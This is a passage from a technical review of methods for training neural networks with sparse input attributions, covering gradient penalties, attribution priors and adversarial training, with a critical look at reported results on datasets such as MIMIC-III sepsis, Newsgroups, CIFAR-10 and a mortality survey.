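$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_j}=\sum_{u\ \text{on}} a_u W_{uj},$$

where $W_{uj}$ connects feature $j$ to hidden unit $u$, $a_u$ connects that unit to the logit, and the sum covers only the units that are on for this input. The entry can be zero because the weights are zero, because the relevant units are off, or because positive and negative terms cancel. In the last two cases the feature can still matter for other inputs. A penalty on the weights alone doesn't distinguish inputs in this way.

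The results fit this account. On all four datasets where Ross and colleagues compared the penalties, the gradient penalty left larger weights than weight decay but fewer effective features. On Adult, the absolute weights summed to 406 with the gradient penalty, 55 with weight decay and 792 in the ordinary network. The network with the gradient penalty had 9 effective features per person, compared with 15 for the one with weight decay and 35 for the ordinary network.

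In the first layer of the sepsis network, weight decay tended to zero out whole hidden units, which makes the network smaller but still lets the remaining units use every feature. The gradient penalty tended to zero out the weights from certain features to all hidden units. On this dataset, the gradient penalty therefore seems to combine global and per-patient sparsity, because some measurements drop out almost entirely and the importance of the others varies between patients.

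### The sepsis case study

The hospital data come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Ross and colleagues used demographic data and readings from four-hour periods, and balanced the numbers of deaths and survivals. They kept each patient's records entirely in either the training or the test set so that the network could not benefit from recognising a patient it had already seen.

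They then plotted the values of several laboratory tests against the gradient of predicted mortality with respect to each test. For many measurements, both very low and very high values are dangerous. A higher body temperature, for example, is good for a patient with hypothermia but bad for one with a fever. The gradient should therefore change sign near the normal range. A logistic regression can't represent this because it gives each feature a single weight.

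The network with the gradient penalty often learned such a pattern, with risk changing smoothly as a value moved out of the normal range. With weight decay, the gradients stayed nearly constant and mostly kept the same sign, even where that made no clinical sense. The ordinary network's gradients had little visible structure. Ross and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions can also give an idea of how a network like this behaves overall, because patients with similar values get similar explanations.

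The plots are suggestive, but they show only some of the tests, and the researchers themselves judged the patterns clinically sensible by comparing them with normal ranges. They did not ask clinicians to rate the explanations or check whether the explanations helped anyone find an error. The patterns could also reflect smoothness more than sparsity. The penalised network still has 20 effective features out of 47, which is a long list for a doctor to read.

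### Did the sparsity come at no cost to accuracy?

On Newsgroups, the gradient penalty in *The Neural LASSO* reduced the number of effective features from 4,167 to 35, but it also lowered the AUC from 0.900 to 0.820, below even an ordinary logistic regression at 0.891. The AUC probably fell because many different words each carry a little evidence. The paper's introduction claims that the penalty makes explanations more concise "at no cost to accuracy", but its later wording is more careful, and Ross and colleagues say that the penalised network does much worse on Newsgroups. Weight decay left 269 features and gave an AUC of 0.862. Since the paper gives results for only one strength of each penalty, we can't tell whether a weaker gradient penalty would have beaten weight decay at 269 features.

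The largest gain on real data, on the sepsis task, also shrinks against better baselines. The penalty raises the AUC from 0.708 to 0.827, but the ordinary network had overfitted, meaning that it had learned accidental details of the training data. Logistic regression without any penalty reached 0.809, and the neural network with weight decay reached 0.816. A fair estimate of the gain over a sensibly trained alternative is therefore 0.01 to 0.02. Some of that may come from smoother predictions in general, since double backpropagation was already known to improve accuracy without aiming at sparsity.

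The MNIST results nearly match the claim in the introduction. With the penalty, the effective number of pixels fell by 59% and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. This drop in accuracy amounts to about 90 errors instead of 70 on the standard test set of 10,000 images, a difference that could be due to chance.

CIFAR-10 is the clearest failure. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points, while the effective number of features fell by less than 3%, from 1,472 to 1,432. With 10,000 test images, the accuracy drop is nearly three times its standard error, so the choice of test images probably doesn't explain it. A second training run might have given a different result, but the paper reports only one number for each model, without error bars. The paper describes the penalised gradients on images as smaller, sparser and easier to relate to the picture. On CIFAR-10 they may be smaller and easier to relate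 to the picture, but the effective number of features barely supports the claim that they are sparser.

In a later experiment, Ross trained a larger image network on CIFAR-10 with each norm and also found that the L1 gradients were not significantly sparser than the L2 gradients. He suggests that pixel-level sparsity may be neither fully achievable nor desirable for complex images, where a single pixel means little on its own. CIFAR-10 is the only one of the six datasets with a direct test of L1 against L2, because *The Neural LASSO* does not include an L2 gradient penalty in its comparisons. For the tabular data and the posts, the argument that the L1 norm in particular causes the sparsity is based on theory and the analogy with the lasso.

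The claim holds for the synthetic data and Adult, and roughly for MNIST. It holds for sepsis only in the sense that the penalty did no harm, and it fails for Newsgroups and CIFAR-10.

### Later uses

Later researchers have borrowed the penalty more often than they have tested it. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses an L1 gradient penalty as a baseline for its own method, in experiments repeated 200 times. Its version first averages the absolute gradient of each feature over all examples and then adds up the averages, which sounds like a penalty on global importance. But the order of two sums makes no difference:

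$$\sum_j\frac1N\sum_n|g_{nj}|=\frac1N\sum_n\sum_j|g_{nj}| ,$$

where $g_{nj}$ is the gradient of feature $j$ at example $n$. The right-hand side is the average L1 norm per example, as in the Neural LASSO. The L1 norm thus has no built-in preference for per-input sparsity over global sparsity. Between models with the same total steepness, only the data favour one or the other.

A small change to the formula makes the penalty favor using the same features across examples. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* (2023) introduces Deep Lasso, which computes the Euclidean length of each feature's gradients across examples and adds up the lengths. Suppose there are two examples and each needs a gradient of 1 on some feature. If both use the same feature, the penalty is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx1.41$. If they use different features, it is $1+1=2$. The method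 therefore selects features for the whole dataset, and for linear regression it reduces to the ordinary lasso. In one setting of the benchmark, with eleven datasets, networks trained on the features it selected had an average rank of 1.91, compared with 6.55 for features selected by the lasso. This result shows that gradient penalties are useful for choosing features for a whole dataset, but it isn't evidence that they reduce the number of features used for each input.

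Other work applies the same idea to functions with many outputs. The derivatives of such a function form a table called the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. Computing the whole table during training takes roughly one backward pass per row or column. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (2026) avoids this by altering a few randomly chosen inputs at a time and penalising the number of outputs that change.

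*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) puts an L1 penalty on a Jacobian and checks whether its entries became sparser or merely smaller. If all entries had shrunk by the same factor, every norm of the Jacobian would have fallen at about the same rate. The norms fell at different rates, and although the entries became slightly smaller overall, most of the change was an increase in sparsity. This is encouraging for L1 penalties on derivatives in general, but the paper does not test the derivatives of a classifier with respect to pixels, words or columns. None of these later works repeats the six-dataset comparison, so apart from Ross's experiment on CIFAR-10, the figures for the Neural LASSO still come from the original 2017 runs.

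## What changes when the penalty acts on attributions other than the gradient?

A gradient penalty acts on the network's slope only at the training examples, so a network can satisfy it by saturating, which leaves it flat at those points and steep between them. Attributions such as integrated gradients account for the whole change in output between a baseline and the input, so a feature can still receive attribution when the network is flat at the training example. But these attributions take more computation, and the L1 norm is a poor penalty for them.

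### The general form

Erion, Janizek and colleagues set out the general method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They train a network with

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta;X)+\lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta,X)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, and $\Phi$ is a table of attributions with one row per example and one column per feature. $\Omega$ can be any function with usable derivatives that turns this table into a single number. It is called an attribution prior because it expresses a belief, held before training, about what the attributions should look like. The Neural LASSO is the special case in which $\Phi$ holds input gradients and $\Omega$ adds up their magnitudes.

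Many attribution priors push each attribution towards a target value, and so need a source of targets. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) takes this approach with integrated gradients on text. Erion and colleagues instead penalise relations between attributions. One of their priors encourages neighbouring pixels to have similar attributions, another does the same for related genes, and a third encourages sparsity.

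### Expected gradients

Integrated gradients is slow to use in training because each attribution takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Erion and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it made training up to 30 times slower. The method also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can skew the attributions. With a black image as the baseline, for example, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero.

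Their alternative, expected gradients, averages over baselines drawn from the training data $D$:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

To estimate it, we pick a random training example $x'$ as the reference and a random point on the line from $x'$ to $x$, then multiply the gradient at that point by $x-x'$. Take the function $1-\max(0,1-x)$ again, with an input of 2 and a reference of 0. A single draw gives 2 if the random point falls in the half of the line nearer the reference, and 0 otherwise. Neither value equals the change in output, which is 1, but their average does.

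Such rough estimates work in training for the same reason that small batches do, because each step changes the weights only slightly and the errors of many steps largely cancel. Erion and colleagues therefore argue that one reference per example is enough. Each step then needs only one additional gradient evaluation, and over a full pass through the data every training example serves as a reference. The references can come from the current batch. Explaining a finished model takes more references because no later steps correct the errors. Erion and colleagues found that the attributions settled after 100 to 200 references.

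The averaging argument is not exact for sparsity penalties, because they use the magnitudes of attributions. Suppose a linear model uses income and an applicant earns exactly the average, so her true attribution for income is zero. With one random reference, the estimate is positive or negative depending on whether the reference earns less or more than she does. Its magnitude is almost never zero, so income is penalized as if it mattered for her. Using more references reduces this error. Erion and colleagues used one reference for the smoothness prior on images but 100 in their sparsity experiment, so their evidence that one is enough does not cover sparsity penalties.

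Averaging over many baselines, as expected gradients does, may also spread explanations over more features. *GANMEX* (2020) found that, on image classifiers, expected gradients had a lower Gini index (less sparse attributions) than the other gradient-based methods on every dataset.

### Why the L1 norm no longer favours few features

Expected gradients satisfies completeness, so the attributions of one prediction have a fixed sum:

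$$\sum_i\phi_i(x)=F(x)-\mathbb{E}_{x'}F(x')=\Delta(x),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \sum_i|\phi_i(x)|\ge|\Delta(x)| .$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal when all the attributions have the same sign. Suppose the output is 2 above its average and the model has four features.

| Attributions | L1 norm | Sum of squares | Gini index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
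| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (3, −1, 0, 0) | 4 | 10 | 0.63 |

The L1 norm is the same whether one feature accounts for the whole change or four features share it. The sum of squares is worse, because it is lower when features share the change. A network can lower the L1 norm in only two ways. It can remove contributions that cancel each other, like the 3 and the −1 in the last row, which sometimes removes a feature. Or it can shrink $\Delta$ by moving every prediction closer to the average, which only makes the network less confident.

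The L1 norm of the input gradient is not fixed in this way. It is lower when the network relies on features that need less slope to separate the classes, which is how the Neural LASSO can favour the better of two overlapping columns.

Erion and colleagues object to the L1 norm for another reason, its dependence on scale. A model that puts weight $w$ on one feature receives a larger penalty than one that puts $w/(2p)$ on each of $p$ features, although the second model uses all of them. For the same reason, they divided each attribution map by its standard deviation before applying their image prior.

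Measures that ignore scale, such as the Gini index and entropy, avoid both problems, but these two can disagree. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which studies explanations of already trained models, reports that the Gini index rewards a map with a few extremely large values even if the other pixels are still noisy, while entropy penalises the noise.

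### The Gini penalty and what it averages

The sparsity prior first averages the magnitude of each feature's attribution over all $n$ examples, where $\phi_i^\ell$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for example $\ell$. It then rewards a high Gini index of the $d$ averages:

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^n|\phi_i^\ell|,\qquad \Omega_{\text{sparse}}=-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|\bar\phi_i-\bar\phi_j|}{d\,\sum_i\bar\phi_i}=-2\,G(\bar\phi).$$

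The paper has $n$, the number of examples, where this formula has $d$, the number of features. The fraction equals twice the Gini index only with $d$. The mistake only rescales $\lambda$, but the factor can be large, and would be about 110 with 13,000 examples and 118 features.

The prior acts on averages, so it enforces global sparsity. Suppose model A's attributions are $(1,0)$ for one applicant and $(0,1)$ for another, while model B's are $(0.7,\,0.3)$ for both. Model A uses only one feature per applicant, but its average attributions are $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which have a Gini index of 0. Model B uses two features for each applicant but has a Gini index of 0.2, so it scores better under the prior.

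A per-input version would compute the index for each example first and average afterwards:

$$\Omega_{\text{local}}=-\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^n\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\big||\phi_i^\ell|-|\phi_j^\ell|\big|}{d\,\sum_i|\phi_i^\ell|}.$$

The average index is now 0.5 for model A (the maximum with two features) and 0.2 for model B, so the preference reverses. Erion and colleagues did not test this version. Chalasani and colleagues compute the Gini index of each input's attributions, and *TriGuard* (2025) computes their entropy, but both use these numbers to evaluate models rather than train them. The closest work to a test is a 2025 entropy penalty for decision trees, described below.

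The Gini index of the averaged attributions can never exceed the average of the examples' individual indices, if we weight each example by its total attribution. A model with high global sparsity must therefore have fairly concentrated attributions for typical inputs too. The reverse doesn't hold, as model A shows.

### The mortality experiment

Erion and colleagues tested the sparsity prior on an American health survey from the 1970s. It covers 13,000 patients and 35 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, which became 118 features once each category had its own column. The networks had to predict whether a patient was still alive ten years later. Erion and colleagues trained each network on only 100 patients, used another 100 to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples and tried 121 strengths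 for most penalties.

The Gini prior on expected gradients gave a higher test AUC and sparser models than every alternative except a variant that added an L1 term, which did not differ significantly from it on either measure. The table gives paired t statistics for the Gini prior's advantage over some of the alternatives, each calculated as the average advantage divided by its standard error over the 200 repetitions.

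| Alternative | Advantage in AUC (t) | Advantage in sparsity (t) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| Gini on input gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| L2 on expected gradients | 16.6 | 35.4 |
| L1 on input gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

These statistics measure how consistent an advantage is, not its size in AUC points. Dividing them by the square root of 200 gives the advantage in standard deviations of the difference between two runs, which is about 0.3 for the L1 penalty on weights and 1.3 for the L1 penalty on input gradients.

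The L1 gradient penalty did poorly here, closer to no penalty than to the Gini prior on both measures. Replacing just the L1 norm with the Gini index made the models much sparser, and replacing just the input gradients with expected gradients improved their predictions. Ordinary L1 weight decay came closest to the Gini prior in AUC, whereas on the sepsis data in *The Neural LASSO* the gradient penalty had slightly outperformed weight decay. The results may differ because of the size of the training set, or because *The Neural LASSO* penalises the gradient of a measure of confidence, while the version here seems to penalise the gradient of the output itself.

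The sparsity results deserve less weight than the AUC results because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity as the Gini index of the averaged expected gradients, the same quantity that their prior maximises during training. Counting features, or testing the model after removing those with small attributions, would have been a more independent comparison.

The experiment also gives little evidence about how well a per-input method would work. With 100 patients and 118 features, a network easily learns accidental patterns, and ignoring most features for every patient is a direct remedy. A per-input penalty lets the network use each feature for some patients, so it still has to learn the effects of all 118 from the same 100 records. The gain in AUC might therefore not carry over. The argument against the L1 norm still applies, because completeness holds for each prediction separately.

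### A cheaper attribution

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, show how to get integrated gradients from a single gradient evaluation. Each layer of a network usually adds a constant, the bias, to its weighted sums. Without biases, many common networks, including those built from rectified linear units, satisfy

$$F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\ge 0 .$$

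Differentiating both sides shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ equals the gradient at $x$ for any positive $\alpha$. The gradient is the same along the line from zero to the input, so no averaging is necessary. With zero as the baseline, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, which Hesse and colleagues call X-Gradient. The one-unit network in the worked example of a training step had no biases. Its input was $(1,\,0.25)$ and its gradient was $(2,\,0.4)$, so the attributions are 2 and 0.1, which add up to the logit of 2.1.

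When the mortality experiment was repeated with the same Gini prior, X-Gradient gave a higher AUC than the other attributions that need only one gradient evaluation, including expected gradients with one reference. Expected gradients needed about 32 references to match X-Gradient's AUC and slightly exceeded it with more. This is further evidence that one reference is too few for a sparsity prior, at least on small data.

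X-Gradient was about 130 times faster than the method with 32 references when training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on two images at a time. Each step took 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB of memory with X-Gradient, compared with 1.12 seconds and 14.57 GB with 32 references. Such a small batch is unusual, and the ratio may differ for larger ones.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The share of images with the right class among the top five guesses fell from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50, and by less than a percentage point for two older networks. On the mortality data, the AUC hardly changed. But a network without biases always outputs zero when every feature is zero. When the columns are standardised, a patient with average values has zero for every feature, so the model must give that patient a probability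 of death of exactly one half, however common death is. The AUC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.

The zero baseline can also make attributions look sparser than they should, because any feature whose value is zero gets an attribution of zero, even if the prediction depends on it. In *GANMEX*, integrated gradients with a zero baseline produced some of the sparser maps, and the paper suggests this may be because they hid important features.

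### Masking features with low gradients

Saliency-guided training puts no penalty on attributions. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use the gradient to decide which features the network should be able to do without. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient for each example and rank the features by it.
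2. Replace the $k$ lowest-ranked features to get a masked copy $\tilde x$. In images and time series, the replacements are random values from the feature's range. In text, each masked word becomes a copy of the preceding high-ranked word.
3. Run the network on both versions and update the weights to reduce

$$H\big(y,f(x)\big)+\lambda\,D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predicted probabilities differ between the two versions. It is zero when masking the features does not change those probabilities. As printed, the ranking uses signed gradients, which would mask features with strongly negative gradients first. The discussion implies that the ranking should use the gradients' magnitude, so someone implementing the method should check which is intended.

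This is a per-input constraint, because each example has its own masked features. It also tests large changes to those features, so a feature with a near-zero gradient still raises the loss if larger changes to it affect the output. However, the constraint doesn't push the network to ignore more than $k$ features. If $k$ is half of an image's 784 pixels, the network can use the other 392 without penalty.

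The gradient serves only to rank the features, so training needs no second differentiation, but it is still slow. On CIFAR-10, Ismail and colleagues report 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, or about 155 minutes. Standard training takes 118 passes at 24 seconds each, or about 47 minutes, and uses half as much memory.

Their evidence for sparsity on images is mainly example maps and plots of rescaled gradients, in which most values are closer to zero than after ordinary training. On MNIST, accuracy also fell faster when they blacked out the pixels with the largest attributions, so the network depended on those pixels.

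The text experiments used two scores from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted probability when the words the explanation identifies as important are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, so lower is better. For movie reviews with gradient explanations, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 and sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013. The changes were smaller on two other text datasets. Sufficiency may have improved partly because the network had trained on texts with most of the unimportant words overwritten, while the ordinary network had not.

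The results for time series depend on the type of network. On ten synthetic datasets where the informative features are known, saliency-guided training increased the precision with which all six attribution methods identified those features for a convolutional network. For a transformer, precision fell with five of the six. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) later combined saliency-guided training with adversarial training for medical images.

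### Sparsity priors since 2025

Recent work has turned from the Gini index to entropy, often computed for each input. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) adds the entropy of a text model's attention weights to the loss. These weights determine how much each word contributes to an internal average, so they are part of the model's computation, not an attribution of its output. *Privacy-Preserving Explainable AIoT Application via SHAP Entropy Regularization* (2025) instead rewards high entropy in explanations of household energy forecasts, so that they spread over many features and reveal less about the household.

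*SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models* (Saadallah, 2025) reports the closest test of a per-input sparsity prior. For each prediction, it penalises the entropy of the normalised magnitudes of the SHAP values, which are based on the same idea as the Shapley–Shubik method. Like expected gradients, SHAP values have a fixed sum, so a measure that ignores scale is the right choice. The model is LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees.

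On five classification datasets with 4 to 30 features, the average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65, which is roughly equivalent to going from 6.2 equally important features to 5.2. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.914 to 0.921. On five regression datasets, the entropy fell only from 1.17 to 1.12. On the classification datasets, a single decision tree had a much lower entropy of 1.25 but also a lower F1 score of 0.885.

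These changes are small, and the paper, a short workshop contribution, gives no error bars. It also doesn't explain how the penalty affects the growth of the trees, which have no weights to adjust by gradient descent. Saadallah always combines the entropy penalty with a second one, meant to give similar inputs similar attributions. As written, the second penalty compares every pair of inputs, similar or not, so it pushes the model towards the same attributions for every input. The experiment therefore can't separate per-input sparsity from global sparsity.

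## Why does adversarial training also make attributions sparse?

Adversarial training is a defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong. It replaces each training example with the slightly altered version that raises the network's loss the most. When the limit on the alteration applies to each feature separately, this is close to adding an L1 penalty on the input gradient. Networks trained this way often have sparser attributions, even though the procedure doesn't involve attributions.

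### From altered inputs to an L1 penalty

Let $\delta$ be the alteration and $\varepsilon$ the most that any single feature may change. Adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ for every }i} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum has no simple formula for a deep network, so researchers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every feature a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any feature that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. After several steps, an ordinary training update adjusts the network's weights using the altered input. This avoids the second differentiation that a gradient penalty requires, but each step requires another forward and backward pass.

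The link to sparsity comes from assuming that $\varepsilon$ is small. The loss then changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i\delta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each term of the sum is largest when $\delta_i$ equals $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as the derivative, and it then contributes $\varepsilon\,|\partial L/\partial x_i|$. Adding up the terms gives

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_1 .$$

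Every feature that affects the loss gives the adversary another way to raise it, so depending on fewer features can make a network more robust. If the limit applied to the Euclidean length of $\delta$ instead, the same argument would give $\varepsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient. When features overlap, like the two loan columns in the comparison of L1 and L2 penalties, limiting the change to each feature therefore favours relying on the better one, while a Euclidean limit favours relying on both.

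This penalty depends on the number of features. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows as the square root of the number of features for many standard architectures. It also reports a one-to-one relationship between average gradient norms and vulnerability in experiments. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many features as one of 32 by 32, so the same $\varepsilon$ gives an initial penalty about seven times as large. This makes values of $\varepsilon$ from different datasets hard to compare.

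Like double backpropagation, adversarial training penalises the gradient of the loss, whereas the Neural LASSO penalises the gradient of the network's certainty. With two classes, the approximate penalty is $\varepsilon(1-p)\|\nabla z\|_1$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $z$ the logit. The factor $1-p$ misleadingly suggests that the penalty has almost no effect on confident correct predictions, as a linear model can illustrate.

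### The exact penalty for a linear model

Let the score be $\langle w,x\rangle=\sum_i w_ix_i$ and the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The loss is $g(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$ for some non-decreasing function $g$, which is $g(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$ in logistic regression. The adversary wants to lower $y\langle w,x\rangle$. The best way is to move each feature by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score for the correct class by $\varepsilon|w_i|$ per feature. Chalasani and colleagues therefore get the worst-case loss without any approximation:

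$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y;w)=g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\langle w,x\rangle\big).$$

Adversarial training acts on confident predictions as long as the permitted changes could make them much less confident. Suppose the model gives the correct class a logit of 4.6 (a probability of 0.99), and its weights have an L1 norm of 30. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary can lower the logit by 3. The ordinary loss is 0.010, the first-order formula predicts a worst-case loss of 0.040, and the actual worst-case loss is 0.184. The pressure to reduce the L1 norm is about 17 times as strong as the first-order formula implies.

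Unlike in the lasso, the L1 norm here is inside $g$. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights less strongly once the model classifies the examples correctly by a wide margin even after the worst permitted change, whereas the lasso penalty stays equally strong throughout training.

### Which features lose weight

Chalasani and colleagues use this formula to work out which weights shrink. They first shift each feature so that its averages in the two classes lie equally far on either side of zero. The strength of feature $i$ is then

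$$a_i=\mathbb{E}[y\,x_i]=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i\mid y=1]-\mathbb{E}[x_i\mid y=-1]\big),$$

or half the difference between its averages in the two classes. Differentiating the worst-case loss shows that one training step with a learning rate of 1 changes the weight by

$$\Delta w_i=g'\cdot\big(y\,x_i-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\big),$$

where $g'$ is the slope of $g$ for that example. The first term moves the weight in whichever direction helps to predict the label, and the second always pulls it towards zero. Their theorem describes the average of this change over the data. For a feature that is independent of the others once we know the label, and whose weight isn't zero,

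$$\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta w_i]\le\bar g'\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_i)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar g'$ is the average slope. The left side is positive if the weight moves away from zero and negative if it shrinks. The two sides become equal as the weight approaches zero. For larger weights the left side is generally smaller, because the examples in which the feature points most clearly to the right label are also the ones the model already gets right, and these have the smallest slopes.

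Suppose two features have positive weights and $\varepsilon=0.1$. For the feature of strength 0.5, the bound is $0.4\,\bar g'$, so its weight may grow, and will grow while it is small. For the feature of strength 0.05, the bound is $-0.05\,\bar g'$, so its weight must shrink on average. In ordinary training, $\varepsilon=0$ and both bounds are positive, so the weak feature can keep gaining weight.

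Like the lasso-penalised parameters described earlier, the weak feature's weight doesn't settle at exactly zero. When the weight is zero, the adversary cannot exploit it and its expected change, by the theorem, is $\bar g'a_i$, so it starts to grow again and then hovers around zero.

The theorem has several restrictions:

- It covers a network with one layer and a convex loss, such as the logistic loss.
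- It describes one average step, not the weights at the end of training. The average slope falls as the model improves, so the effect is strongest early on.
- If features are related even among examples with the same label, as income and savings might be, the result applies only to a weighted average over the group. Individual weights in the group may behave differently.
- The version for three or more classes needs independence between all features and a further condition on the data.

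The scaling of the features also matters, because $\varepsilon$ and $a_i$ are in the units of the feature. Suppose half of all applicants are refused, and 4% of the refused applicants but none of the approved ones have a recent bankruptcy, recorded as 1 or 0. The strength of this column is only 0.02 in absolute value, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ its weight shrinks, even though every applicant with a bankruptcy is refused. If we standardise the column, its strength rises to 0.14 and its weight can grow. In a one-layer model the weights are the same for everyone, so the theorem is about global sparsity. Adversarial training can therefore remove the rare but decisive columns that per-input sparsity is supposed to keep.

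### Integrated gradients and stable explanations

In a one-layer model, sparse weights lead directly to sparse integrated gradients. If the output $F$ is a smooth function of $\langle w,x\rangle$ and the baseline is $x'$, then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=\big[F(x)-F(x')\big]\,\frac{w_i(x_i-x'_i)}{\sum_j w_j(x_j-x'_j)} .$$

Each feature's share of the change in output equals its share of the change in the score, so a feature with zero weight has an attribution of zero. If income accounts for 3 of the 4 points by which an applicant's score exceeds the baseline, and her probability of approval is 0.4 higher, then income's attribution is 0.3.

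Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for one-layer models with a convex loss, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable explanations:

$$L(x)+\max_{|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta).$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')$ attributes the change in the loss between $x$ and a nearby input $x'$ to the features. The equation follows mostly from completeness. Under the worst-case alteration, every feature's contribution raises the loss, so the magnitudes of the contributions add up to the total increase. A natural measure of instability is how much the explanation of a prediction changes when the input moves slightly. Chalasani and colleagues start from that measure but replace it with the attributions for the change in loss, arguing that the two are intuitively similar. They prove the equivalence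 only for the replacement, so "stable" here refers to the replacement, not the original measure.

### Results on five datasets

Chalasani and colleagues compared how adversarial training and an L1 penalty on the weights affect sparsity. They trained logistic regressions on two tabular datasets, Mushroom (whether mushrooms are edible) and Spambase (spam emails), and convolutional networks on three image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format as MNIST) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the average gain in the Gini index of the integrated gradients over an ordinary model, followed by the loss of accuracy on unaltered test data in percentage points.

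| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | Adversarial training: Gini gain; accuracy loss | L1 on weights: Gini gain; accuracy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06; 0.8 | 0.004; 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06; 4.7 | 0.008; 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081; 0.57 | 0.022; 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06; 2.5 | 0.06; 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17; 0.9 | 0.15; 0.1 |

If $k$ of $d$ features share the attribution equally and the rest get none, the Gini index is $1-k/d$, so a gain of 0.06 means that another 6% of all the features get no attribution. In an MNIST image, that is 47 of the 784 pixels. The same gain is a larger change when few features had attribution to begin with. Going from 0.90 to 0.96 more than halves their number, while going from 0.50 to 0.56 reduces it by only about an eighth. Chalasani and colleagues report gains rather than the index itself because images that are mostly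 black, as in MNIST, can have sparse attributions even after ordinary training.

The two methods perform about equally well on the tabular data, as the theory suggests, because both shrink the L1 norm of the weights. On the mushroom data, the sparsity is again global, since several features that the ordinary model relied on have almost no average attribution after adversarial training.

On images, adversarial training produced much larger gains in sparsity. DeepSHAP, a fast way of approximating SHAP values in deep networks, gave similar results, with gains of 0.06 against 0.007 on MNIST and 0.08 against 0.003 on Fashion-MNIST. But adversarial training was better in both sparsity and accuracy only on CIFAR-10. On the other two image datasets it also lost more accuracy, so the table alone doesn't settle the comparison. Chalasani and colleagues also plotted results for a range of strengths on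 four of the datasets, and these plots show that adversarial training gave sparser attributions at similar accuracy. Their claim of "little or no drop in performance" is hard to reconcile with a loss of 4.7 points on Fashion-MNIST.

The adversarial networks also trained for longer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, for 100,000 steps compared with 25,000 for the others. On MNIST, each adversarial step included 40 steps of projected gradient descent, so adversarial training used about 160 times as many gradient computations in total. Some of the gain on these two datasets could therefore come from longer training. On CIFAR-10 all the networks trained for 70,000 steps, so that result is the most convincing of the three.

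### Networks with more than one layer

The theorem doesn't explain the image results. In a deep network, a pixel has no single weight that could shrink, and its average value over all photographs of a class reveals little about its role in one of them. The first-order argument still applies, but it predicts a smaller L1 norm, which a network can also achieve by making its function flatter everywhere.

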